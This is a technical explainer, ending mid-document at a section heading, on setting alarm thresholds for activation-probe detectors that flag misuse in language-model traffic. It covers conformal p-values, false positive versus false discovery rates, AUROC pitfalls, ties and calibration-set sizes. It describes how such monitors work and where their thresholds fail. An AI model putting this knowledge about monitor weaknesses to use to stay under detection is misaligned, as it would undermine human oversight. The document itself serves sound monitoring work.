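# Conformal Calibration and False Discovery Rate Control for Activation-Based Detectors at Low False Positive Rates

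## Detectors that read a model's activations, and why rare harms demand few false alarms

An activation-based detector is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text to score the text for some property, such as whether it asks for help with a cyberattack. When the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The companies that run large language models have begun to use such detectors on their traffic. Nearly all requests in that traffic are harmless, so even a small error rate on harmless requests can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

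Two statistical methods limit false alarms. Conformal calibration uses a sample of known harmless inputs to set the threshold so that new harmless inputs rarely score above it. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure processes a batch of inputs together and limits the share of its alarms that are false. Both methods work regardless of how the detector computes its scores, but they rely on assumptions about the data and need a lot of it at very low error rates.

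### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Through training, the activations come to hold a good deal of information about the text, often in a form that a weighted sum can recover. A probe is a small classifier that recovers this information.

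Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the procedure for Google's Gemini models. They label prompts as cyberattacks or not, run each prompt through the model, and store the activations from one layer near the middle. For the simplest, linear probe, the score of a prompt with $T$ tokens is

$$s = b + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} w^{\top}x_j,$$

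where $x_j$ is the list of activations for token $j$, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b$ is a constant. The logistic function converts $s$ into a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until these numbers lie close to the labels. The language model itself does not change. In use, the operator picks a threshold, and when a score exceeds it the system can withhold the answer or pass the request on for a closer look. Probing began as a diagnostic technique: according to the history in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Alain and Bengio used it in 2016 to find out what information one can read linearly from a frozen model's internal states, and where.

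The formula averages over tokens, and this choice affects false alarms. Averaging dilutes the signal when only one paragraph of a long document is harmful. Taking the highest token score avoids this, but then a single odd token in a harmless document can trigger the alarm. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues try the highest average over any window of ten tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, smooths the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that only a consistent run of suspicious tokens counts. The best choice depends on the target. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) looked for conversations in which a bad answer could do real damage. Probes that took every token into account did best on this task, while a probe on the last token alone did poorly.

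Probes add little computation because the model already computes the activations in order to answer, leaving only the probe's own arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe that reads all the layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A separate language model of 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Other estimates of the reduction range from more than 10,000-fold (Kramár and colleagues) to a millionfold (McKenzie and colleagues), because each team compares a different probe with different monitors. Copying the activations out of the model also adds little delay. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found no measurable delay on a 7-billion-parameter model that handled one request at a time, and a delay of 0.067%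 when it handled eight together.

Probes take so little compute that an operator can score every token of every request, and some do. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag misuse of its Claude models in real time, and that the company expected friction for legitimate security researchers. A probe can also pass suspicious traffic to a second classifier that uses more compute. Cunningham and colleagues tested such a system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the two together would have refused 0.05% of queries.

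### Two rates with different denominators

Call an input that has the property sought a positive, and one that lacks it a negative. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that raise an alarm. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that raise an alarm. Someone who has to work through the alarms cares about a third quantity, the false discovery proportion (FDP), which is the share of the alarms that are false. If a batch of inputs contains $N_0$ negatives and the detector raises $R$ alarms, $V$ of them false, then

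$$\text{FPR} = \frac{V}{N_0}, \qquad \text{FDP} = \frac{V}{R},$$

with the FDP set to zero if there are no alarms. (Strictly, $V/N_0$ is the rate observed in the batch, and the FPR of a detector is the probability of an alarm on a random negative.) The numerators are identical. The FPR divides by all harmless inputs, most of which nobody ever looks at, and the FDP divides by the alarms.

The FDP differs from batch to batch, and its expected value is the false discovery rate (FDR). An FDR of 10% may therefore mean that a tenth of the alarms in every batch are false, or that nine batches out of ten contain no false alarms and every alarm in the tenth is false.

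Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A detector with a TPR of 80% catches 80 of the harmful requests. Its number of false alarms is the FPR multiplied by the 999,900 harmless requests.

| FPR | False alarms | True alarms | False share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 80 | 99.2% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 80 | 92.6% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 80 | 55.6% |

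At an FPR of 1%, a reviewer would open about 125 harmless requests for each harmful one. Even at an FPR of 0.01%, most alarms would be false. For only 10% of alarms to be false, the detector could raise at most about nine false alarms across the million requests, an FPR of roughly 0.0009%.

In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of the inputs is harmful, the expected numbers of alarms give a false share of

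$$\frac{\text{FPR}\,(1-\pi)}{\text{FPR}\,(1-\pi) + \text{TPR}\;\pi}.$$

The false share depends on the size of the FPR relative to the frequency of harm. If 1% of requests were harmful instead of one in 10,000, the 1% FPR in the top row would give a false share of 55%, about the same as the bottom row gives now. The table favors the detector by holding the TPR at 80% throughout. Lowering the FPR of a given detector means raising its threshold, which also reduces true alarms.

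Even a good system can refuse mostly harmless queries. The refusal rate in Anthropic's test was 0.05%, or 500 refusals per million queries. If one query in 10,000 were harmful, as in the example, only 100 of the million would be harmful, so at least 400 of the 500 refusals would fall on harmless queries even if the system caught every harmful one. The true frequency of harm may be quite different.

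*Beyond the Prompt*, from the software company Snowflake, reports a count of this kind. Snowflake's detector examines the recorded actions of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with software tools) rather than a model's activations. Reviewers went through 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in the company's internal data. They confirmed 21 as real detections and 561 as authorised engineering or security work, while 28 were unresolved or needed more context. Between 92% and 97% of the alarms were therefore false. The FPR can't be calculated from these figures, because it also depends on how many harmless sessions raised no alarm. Most of the false alarms came from work such as defensive security reviews and permission checks, which involve actions similar to those in attacks. Kramár and colleagues describe the same difficulty for cyber misuse generally, where harmful prompts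 closely resemble common and valuable requests from defenders.

The same problem arises in medicine. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early neoplasia in patients with Barrett's oesophagus, notes that a model with a low but non-negligible FPR can still produce a prohibitive number of false alarms at real-world prevalence.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

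Researchers commonly summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counted half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-).$$

A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect ranking. The measure needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes but a poor guide to how they will behave at a strict threshold. The part of the curve with an FPR below 0.1% covers one thousandth of its width, so it can add at most 0.001 to the area.

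In an invented test set of 10,000 harmless and 100 harmful requests, Probe A scores 9,900 of the harmless requests below every harmful one. The other 100 harmless requests, say exercises from a computer security course, score above every harmful one. A random harmful request outscores a random harmless one 99% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.99. An FPR of 0.1% allows ten false alarms, but the threshold would have to drop below the scores of all 100 exercises to catch even one harmful request, so the TPR at that FPR is zero.

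Probe B scores 50 of the 100 harmful requests above every harmless one. It does no better than chance on the other 50, whose scores are spread evenly among those of the harmless requests. Its AUROC is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, but it catches half the harmful requests with no false alarms. An operator who can tolerate an FPR of 0.1% should choose probe B, even though a ranking by AUROC would put it far behind.

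The gap is less extreme in real detectors, but it exists. In *Metrics reloaded* (2022), which recommends ways to validate image analysis, a simulated classifier for a rare class has an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32. (Average precision is roughly the share of alarms that are true, averaged over thresholds.) A probe from McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but caught 43% of the high-stakes cases in their test data at an FPR of 1%. Gao objects more generally that AUROC averages over all pairs of positives and negatives, and gives no confidence about the extreme tail of the negatives, where a strict threshold sits. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) reports that antivirus vendors prefer a simpler measure, the TPR at a fixed FPR.

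### Exchangeability and p-values

Using that measure requires knowing the FPR at each threshold. In most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of false alarms and misses on a validation set. Both procedures are reasonable, but neither by itself establishes how far the FPR on future traffic may differ from the rate on the collected data. Establishing that requires an assumption about how the future traffic relates to the collected data.

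Conformal methods assume that data points are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This is weaker than assuming independent draws from one fixed distribution, which are always exchangeable. For example, if two balls are drawn without replacement from an urn of two red and three blue balls, the draws are exchangeable but not independent. Knowing that the first ball is red lowers the probability that the second is red from 2/5 to 1/4. The order of the colors doesn't affect the probability, though, since red then blue has probability 2/5 × 3/4 = 3/10 and blue then red has probability 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10.

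A detector's threshold is set using a calibration set of held-out harmless requests. If a new harmless request is exchangeable with those in the set, its score is as likely as any of theirs to be the highest, ignoring ties. An operator can unintentionally break this assumption by calibrating on short chat messages and then running the detector on long programming tasks. A bound on the false positive rate doesn't require harmful requests to be exchangeable with anything, because only harmless requests can cause false alarms. Some stronger guarantees do require independence, as Gao points out for bounds that must hold with high probability for one particular calibration set.

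Both methods also rely on the p-value, a number computed from data to test a hypothesis, here that an input is negative. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the p-value is at most $u$ is no greater than $u$, for every $u$ between 0 and 1. A detector that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is at most 0.01 therefore has an FPR of at most 1%. But a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the input has a 1% chance of being harmless. In the example with a million requests, a detector with an FPR of 1% raised about 10,079 alarms, and more than 99% of them concerned harmless requests.

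Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik introduced conformal prediction in 1998 to attach valid statements of confidence to the predictions of any learning algorithm. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published their procedure in 1995 for scientists who test many hypotheses at once and can tolerate false discoveries if these are a small share of all their discoveries.

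## What is proved for one input: the conformal p-value

A conformal p-value measures how unusual a probe's score would be for a harmless input. If an operator knew the exact distribution of scores on negatives, the natural p-value for a score $s$ would be the probability that a random negative scores $s$ or higher. Because that distribution is unknown, the conformal method estimates this probability from a sample of negatives, with a small correction that keeps the error rate valid at any sample size. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study this construction for outlier detection, which aims to find data points that don't come from the same distribution as a reference set. Their outliers have low scores, whereas a probe gives suspicious inputs high scores, so the inequalities below are the reverse of theirs.

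### The procedure

1. Train the probe on labelled examples and settle every choice about it, such as the layer and the way of averaging over tokens.
2. Freeze the probe, along with the language model that supplies its activations.
3. Collect $n$ negatives that played no part in the training, and score them. Call the scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$.
4. For a new input with score $s$, count the calibration scores that are at least $s$ and compute

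$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : S_i \ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

5. Raise an alarm if $p \le \alpha$.

Suppose $n = 999$ and $\alpha$ = 1%. If 24 calibration negatives score at least as high as the new input, then $p$ = 25/1,000 = 2.5% and there is no alarm. If six do, then $p$ = 7/1,000 = 0.7% and there is an alarm. The operator can compute the alarm threshold once and store it. The threshold is the $k$-th highest calibration score, where $k$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down, because $p \le \alpha$ exactly when $s$ is greater than that score. In this example it is the tenth highest.

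One set of p-values can also serve several thresholds. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) screens emails for phishing this way. An email with a p-value above 10% passes without review. At 10% or less an analyst reviews it, at 1% or less it goes to a specialist, and at 0.5% or less the system blocks it automatically. If the assumptions hold, at most 10% of legitimate emails are reviewed or blocked, at most 1% go to a specialist or are blocked, and at most 0.5% are blocked.

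### Why a negative rarely raises an alarm

Suppose the new input is a negative and is exchangeable with the calibration negatives. The frozen probe applies the same function to all of them, so their $n+1$ scores are exchangeable too. Assume for now that no two scores are equal, and sort them from highest to lowest. The new score is equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ positions. If it lands in position $r$, then $r-1$ calibration scores lie above it and $p = r/(n+1)$. The p-value therefore takes each of the values $1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), \dots, 1$ with equal probability. The alarm sounds when $r \le \alpha(n+1)$, which is true of $\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$ positions, where the brackets mean rounding down. So

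$$\Pr(p \le \alpha \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

*Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives these two quantities as the lower and upper bounds on the probability. They differ by less than $1/(n+1)$, so if there are no ties and $n$ is much larger than $1/\alpha$, the false positive rate is at most slightly below $\alpha$.

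*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) derives the conformal p-value from a permutation test, which compares a statistic computed on the data with its values after every possible reshuffling. Pitman formalised such tests in 1937, before conformal prediction was developed.

The probability in the formula is taken over the random draw of both the calibration set and the new input. The guarantee is therefore marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets, and an operator with an unlucky set can have an FPR above $\alpha$.

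Since the proof uses only negatives, an operator who knows of 20 attacks can bound the FPR as well as one who knows of 20,000, and a new kind of attack can't loosen the bound. The probe has to be fixed, but it doesn't have to be accurate or related to harm.

Because the bound is so general, it gives no information about the TPR. If a probe ignores the text and outputs a random number, its scores have the same distribution on harmful and harmless requests, so a harmful request also raises an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$. In a stream of a million requests with 100 harmful ones, such a probe at $\alpha$ = 0.1% would raise about 1,000 false alarms and most likely catch none of the harmful requests. A probe that gives every input the same score also satisfies the bound, since every p-value is then 1 and it never raises an alarm. The operator therefore has to measure the TPR separately,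 on known positives. Bista and colleagues advise rejecting a scorer that detects too little at the required FPR.

### The "+1" and the smallest possible p-value

Adding one to the numerator and denominator keeps the p-value above zero. Without it, the p-value would be the plain fraction of calibration scores that are at least $s$, which amounts to setting the threshold at an empirical quantile with a share $\alpha$ of the calibration negatives above it. An input scoring above the whole calibration set would then have a p-value of zero and raise an alarm at any $\alpha$. A new negative scores above the whole set with probability $1/(n+1)$. With 100 calibration negatives, that is about 1%, ten times the target if $\alpha$ is 0.1%.

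Adding one corrects this by including the new input in the group it is compared with. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an equivalent correction that keeps the empirical quantile but allows only a share $\alpha - (1-\alpha)/n$ of the calibration scores above the threshold, instead of $\alpha$. They note that statisticians who ran permutation tests on a random sample of reshufflings commonly left out the added one until Phipson and Smyth showed in 2010 that the omission could badly inflate the error rate.

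The correction also sets a limit on how low $\alpha$ can go. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, which an input gets by scoring above every calibration negative. An alarm is possible only if this value is at most $\alpha$, so

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

For $\alpha$ = 0.1%, the operator needs at least 999 calibration negatives. With 998, the smallest possible p-value is 1/999, just over 0.1%, so no input can raise an alarm. For $\alpha$ = 0.01%, the minimum is 9,999. In the example with a million requests, keeping the false share of alarms at 10% required an FPR of roughly 0.0009%, which would take about 111,000 calibration negatives.

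The table compares the two rules at $\alpha$ = 0.1%. The rates are averages over calibration sets and assume no ties.

| Calibration negatives | Smallest p-value | FPR, conformal rule | FPR, plain quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990% | 0 | 0.990% |
| 998 | 0.1001% | 0 | 0.1001% |
| 999 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.100% |
| 1,000 | 0.0999% | 0.0999% | 0.200% |
| 1,998 | 0.050% | 0.050% | 0.100% |
| 1,999 | 0.050% | 0.100% | 0.100% |
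| 10,000 | 0.010% | 0.100% | 0.110% |

At 998 negatives the plain quantile exceeds the target false positive rate of 0.1% by only 0.0001 percentage points, but at 1,000 its rate is about twice the target. The conformal rate never exceeds 0.1%, but it moves in jumps. At 1,998 negatives it is only about half the target, because the threshold is still the highest calibration score. One more negative moves the threshold down to the second-highest score and doubles the rate. An operator who can choose $n$ should therefore pick a value for which $\alpha(n+1)$ is a whole number. By 10,000 negatives the two rules hardly differ on average.

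A detector calibrated on the minimum number of negatives can still be useless. With exactly 999 negatives at $\alpha$ = 0.1%, a harmful request has to outscore every one of them, so a single strange but harmless request in the calibration set can set the threshold higher than harmful requests score.

### Ties

The proof assumed that all scores are different. When some are equal, the p-value counts every calibration score tied with the new one as if it were higher, which can only make alarms rarer. To show that the bound still holds, let $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$ and call a score extreme if at most $k$ of all $n+1$ scores, including itself, are at least as high. Every extreme score is at least as high as the lowest extreme score, and by definition at most $k$ scores are that high, so at most $k$ scores are extreme. By exchangeability, the new negative's score is one of them with probability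 at most $k/(n+1)$.

The effect of ties depends on where they fall. Suppose that 30 of 999 calibration negatives share the highest score, 0.95, and that $\alpha$ is 1%. A new input that also scores 0.95 has a p-value of 31/1,000, or 3.1%, and raises no alarm. Only inputs above 0.95 can raise one, so if the scorer never goes higher, the detector never raises an alarm. A threshold just below 0.95 would catch these inputs, but about 3% of negatives would then raise an alarm. No threshold gives an FPR near 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the FPR can fall short of $\alpha$ by at most $1/(n+1)$ plus the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score.

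Ties are common when a language model outputs a suspicion score as a round number. In the experiments of Bista and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 returned only 11 distinct scores. A probe's weighted sum rarely repeats exactly, but applying the logistic function to it can create ties, because a computer that stores the result at low precision rounds many high scores to exactly 1. Calibrating on the weighted sum itself avoids these ties.

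Randomisation can use the whole allowance. Let $G$ be the number of calibration scores strictly above $s$, let $E$ be the number equal to it, and draw a random number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1. The randomised p-value is

$$p = \frac{G + U(E+1)}{n+1}.$$

For a negative, this p-value is exactly uniform between 0 and 1, so the FPR averages exactly $\alpha$. In the example, an input that scores 0.95 has $p = 31U/1{,}000$ and raises an alarm when $U$ is at most 10/31, or about 32% of the time. Randomisation also removes the minimum on $n$, but this helps little. With 99 negatives and $\alpha$ = 0.1%, an input that outscores all of them has $p = U/100$ and raises an alarm 10% of the time, so any harmful request would have at most a 10% chance of being caught.

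Breaking ties at random means that two identical inputs can get different decisions. When Bista and colleagues randomised the ties in GPT-4o's scores, 17.2% of the decisions on test emails depended on the random number, and different random seeds disagreed on 7.0%. They kept the deterministic rule so that analysts would see the same decision each time. If a detector blocks requests, a user whose request is blocked could also send it again and get a new random draw.

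### Why the calibration negatives must be new

The proof fails if the calibration negatives were also used to train the probe, although reusing them would save data. Training pushes down the scores of those negatives but not the score of a new one, so the new score is no longer equally likely to land in each position, as the first step of the proof requires.

This can fail badly with a linear probe. With 4,096 activations per layer and fewer training examples than that, there are usually weights that reproduce any set of labels exactly. Suppose training finds weights that give every negative a score of −1 and every positive a score of +1. A new negative that scores −0.9 is above all the training negatives, so it gets the smallest possible p-value and raises an alarm. The FPR is then the share of new negatives that score above −1, which does not depend on $\alpha$. Penalising large weights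 in training narrows the gap between the scores of training negatives and new ones but does not guarantee that it closes.

Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both training and calibration. It adds the new input to the training set with the label "negative", retrains the probe, and compares the scores. All the negatives have then been treated the same way, so exchangeability holds again, provided that the order of the training examples makes no difference. But this requires training a probe for every request. The procedure given above, split conformal prediction, trains only once but has to withhold some negatives from training. For detectors of rare harms this is often a small loss, since positives are usually the scarce examples and calibration uses none of them.

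Reuse can also be indirect. If an operator tries several layers and keeps the one that looks best on the calibration set, that choice adapts the probe to the set. Angelopoulos and colleagues set an exercise in which choosing between two finished models by their errors on the calibration data voids the guarantee. Such comparisons need a separate validation set. Near-duplicates are also a form of reuse, because a calibration negative that nearly repeats a training example will score too low. Bista and colleagues removed duplicate emails for this reason before comparing methods. They also advise collecting fresh negatives and recomputing the ranks after any change to the scorer. For a probe, that includes any update to the underlying language model, since it changes the activations.

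### The same test as a prediction set

Conformal prediction usually produces a set of plausible labels rather than an alarm. For each candidate label, it computes a p-value for the hypothesis that the input has that label, and keeps the labels whose p-values exceed $\alpha$. The class-conditional version computes each label's p-value from only the calibration examples with that label. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the set contains the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for each class separately. With two classes, the detector raises an alarm exactly when the set excludes the label "negative", so the bound on the FPR is the guarantee for the negative class.

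Pooling the classes would give a weaker result. If 1% of inputs are harmful, a method that always outputs the set {negative} is right 99% of the time and misses every harmful input. If half the inputs are harmful, an overall error rate of 1% still allows an FPR of 2%, because all the errors might fall on negatives.

An operator with enough known positives can also compute a p-value for the label "positive", treating low scores as unusual. This bounds the share of positives whose set leaves out "positive". The set can then contain both labels, if the score is ordinary for both classes, or neither, if it is unusual for both. The minimum sample size applies to each class, so with too few known positives the set always includes "positive".

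### Why calibrated probabilities do not bound the FPR

In machine learning, "calibration" more often means adjusting a classifier's outputs to match observed frequencies. Scores are perfectly calibrated in this sense if, for example, exactly 80% of inputs with a score of 0.8 are positive. Temperature scaling works towards this by dividing the probe's score by a constant, fitted to labelled examples, before applying the logistic function. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function that converts scores to probabilities.

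Perfect calibration does not determine the FPR. Suppose a validation set has 500 positives and 500 negatives. A probe gives a score of 0.8 to 600 of these inputs, 480 of them positive, and a score of 0.05 to the other 400, 20 of them positive. Each score equals the fraction of positives among the inputs that received it, so the probe is perfectly calibrated on this set. But an alarm threshold of 0.8 would flag 120 of the 500 negatives, an FPR of 24%. A probe that gives every input the same score, equal to the overall share of positives, is also perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish positives from negatives.

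The probabilities also depend on how common harm is. If the same probe ran on traffic in which one request in 10,000 is harmful, with the score distribution within each class unchanged, only about 0.04% of the requests scoring 0.8 would be harmful. The FPR would still be 24%, because it is computed from negatives alone. A conformal threshold likewise stays valid when the frequency of harm changes, as long as the distribution of negatives stays the same.

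If the probabilities were exact on deployment traffic, at most 1% of alarms at 0.99 or above would be false on average, which is closer to what a reviewer wants to know than the FPR is. But both methods fit their adjustment to a finite sample, and neither guarantees a limit on the error that remains at the extreme scores where a strict threshold is set. Calibration is also hard to check. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that the usual measure of miscalibration, which groups scores into bins, can be arbitrarily far from the true value.

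The adjustment also doesn't improve the detector's ranking. Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so every threshold on the scaled scores corresponds to one on the originals, and every conformal p-value stays the same. Isotonic regression can merge different scores into ties but can't separate equal ones. With either method, the operator still has to choose a threshold, usually from a validation set and without the "+1". Bista and colleagues did this with a target FPR of 1%. On Claude Sonnet 4's coarse scores, both methods gave an FPR of 4.0% on the test emails, the same as a threshold on the unadjusted scores, while the conformal threshold gave 0.8%. On the much finer scores of BERT, an older language model that they trained for the task, temperature scaling gave 0.8% and isotonic regression gave 1.3%. They add that someone who knew the test labels could have picked a threshold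 on the raw scores with the same results as the conformal one.

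## What is proved for a given calibration set, and how much data a very low rate needs

The conformal guarantee averages over calibration sets, but an operator calibrates once and may then keep the threshold for months. If the calibration negatives score unusually low, the threshold will be too low, and the detector will raise too many false alarms until someone recalibrates it. More traffic doesn't correct this, because the threshold is the same for every request. Bates and colleagues describe a company that acquires one expensive data set and builds a detector on it. For this company, the guarantee means only that the method works on average across companies with different data sets.

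A calibration-conditional guarantee is more useful because it keeps the FPR of the threshold actually computed at or below $\alpha$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set. If $\delta$ is 5%, at most 5% of calibration sets drawn this way give a threshold whose FPR exceeds $\alpha$. Such a guarantee requires knowing how much the true FPR varies from one calibration set to another.

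### How the true rate varies

Suppose the calibration negatives are drawn independently from the same distribution as deployment negatives, and that no scores tie. For each calibration score $S_i$, let $U_i$ be the probability that a new negative scores higher. The operator can't compute $U_i$, but it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of scores. This is because a negative's score falls in the top 3% of that distribution 3% of the time, and the same holds for any other percentage.

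The conformal threshold is the $\ell$-th highest calibration score, with $\ell = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$. Its true FPR is the value of $U$ for that score, which is the $\ell$-th smallest of $n$ independent uniform numbers. This is at most $x$ exactly when at least $\ell$ of the $n$ numbers are at most $x$, so

$$\Pr(\text{FPR} \le x) = \sum_{j=\ell}^{n} \binom{n}{j} x^j (1-x)^{n-j}.$$

The right-hand side is the distribution function of a Beta($\ell$, $n+1-\ell$) distribution. Its mean is $\ell/(n+1)$, the average rate from the previous section. Its standard deviation divided by its mean is

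$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-\ell}{\ell\,(n+2)}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\alpha}}$$

when $\alpha$ is small. The relative spread therefore depends on $n\alpha$, roughly the number of calibration negatives at or above the threshold. A target ten times lower needs ten times as many negatives for the same relative precision.

The table gives the relative spread and, in brackets, the range that contains the true FPR for the middle 90% of calibration sets.

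| Calibration negatives | α = 1% | α = 0.1% | α = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 31% (0.54–1.57%) | 100% (0.005–0.30%) | no alarms possible |
| 9,999 | 9.9% (0.84–1.17%) | 32% (0.054–0.157%) | 100% (0.0005–0.030%) |
| 99,999 | 3.1% (0.95–1.05%) | 10% (0.084–0.117%) | 32% (0.0054–0.0157%) |
| 999,999 | 1.0% (0.98–1.02%) | 3.2% (0.095–0.105%) | 10% (0.0084–0.0117%) |

With 999 negatives and a target of 0.1%, one operator in 20 gets an FPR above 0.30%. On a million mostly harmless requests, that operator would see at least about 3,000 false alarms instead of the expected 1,000.

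More calibration data narrows the range of likely true FPRs but does not make it rare for the true FPR to exceed the target. With 9,999 negatives and a target of 0.1%, it does so in about 46% of calibration sets. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, found a similar result with the plain empirical quantile. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, about half of them negatives, and for each chose the lowest threshold at which the observed FPR was no more than 5%. About half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Choosing the threshold by five-fold cross-validation, which averages the observed FPR over five parts of the data, did no better.

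An experiment on real emails shows similar variation. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, randomly split a spam data set eight times, each time with 999 messages for calibration and 1,000 for testing. With a separate 5% error target for each class, the error rate on legitimate email averaged 5.1% but ranged from 3.7% to 6.9%. This range overstates the variation in the true rate because some of it comes from the limited size of the test sets.

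### A threshold that holds with confidence 1 − δ

The same calculation shows how to choose a safer threshold. If the operator uses the $r$-th highest calibration score, its FPR exceeds $\alpha$ exactly when fewer than $r$ of the calibration negatives lie in the top share $\alpha$ of the true distribution. The probability of this is

$$\Pr(\text{FPR} > \alpha) = \sum_{j=0}^{r-1} \binom{n}{j} \alpha^j (1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

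The operator computes this sum for $r = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ and keeps the largest $r$ for which it is at most $\delta$. With 9,999 negatives, $\alpha$ = 0.1% and $\delta$ = 5%, the threshold is the fifth-highest score, compared with the tenth-highest under the ordinary conformal rule. The average FPR falls to 0.05%, half the target. Gao applied the method to activation monitors with a target FPR of 5% and the same $\delta$. The method selected the 12th-highest score with 372 independent negatives, instead of the conformal rule's 18th, and the second-highest with 100 negatives, instead of the fifth.

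As with the average guarantee, ties can only lower the true FPR, provided that a new input must score strictly above the threshold to raise an alarm.

If even the highest calibration score fails the test, no lower score can pass. For $r = 1$ the sum reduces to $(1-\alpha)^n$, which is at most $\delta$ only if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

For small $\alpha$ and $\delta$ = 5% this is about $3/\alpha$, three times the minimum for the average guarantee.

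| Target α | Minimum n, average guarantee | Minimum n, 95% confidence | n at which the tenth-highest score qualifies, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 311 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 1,568 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | about 15,700 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 | about 157,000 |

With the minimum number of calibration negatives, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the average FPR is only a third of the target. The detector therefore misses harmful requests that a threshold with an FPR closer to the target would catch. With enough negatives to set the threshold at the tenth-highest score, the average FPR is about 64% of the target. The FPR of about 0.0009% in the million-request example would require about 333,000 negatives at 95% confidence.

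The minimum number of negatives depends much less on $\delta$ than on $\alpha$. At a target of 0.1%, it is 2,302 for $\delta$ = 10% and 4,603 for $\delta$ = 1%, so reducing $\delta$ tenfold only doubles it. Reducing $\alpha$ tenfold multiplies it by ten.

This method predates activation monitors and comes from Neyman-Pearson classification, a branch of statistics that looks for the classifier with the fewest misses among those whose FPR stays below a set limit. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) modified the plain empirical quantile, setting the threshold at one of the sorted scores of held-out negatives. Tong and colleagues then used the exact binomial sum above, which works for any classifier that outputs a score, and derived the minimum sample size. Their worked examples swap two values. By their formula, $\alpha$ = 10% with $\delta$ = 5% needs 29 negatives,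 and $\alpha$ = 5% with $\delta$ = 10% needs 45. In their simulation, the new threshold kept the true FPR below 5% in at least 95% of the data sets.

Vovk had reached the corresponding result for conformal prediction in 2012 and pointed out that it also follows from the classical theory of tolerance regions, which are regions that contain a required share of a population with a stated confidence. He gave a simpler bound too, in which the FPR exceeds $\alpha$ by at most

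$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. This is adequate for a target of 10% but useless for very low ones. To bring the margin down to 0.1 percentage points at $\delta$ = 5%, the operator would need about 1.5 million negatives, and even then the bound on the FPR would be twice a target of 0.1%. The exact sum can certify 0.1% with 2,995. Vovk himself calls the simple bound somewhat crude, so anyone planning data collection for a low FPR should use the exact one.

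The result covers split conformal prediction. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) notes that no comparable finite-sample result was known for other distribution-free methods. An operator who switches to full conformal prediction to save data may therefore lose this guarantee.

### Why exchangeability is not enough

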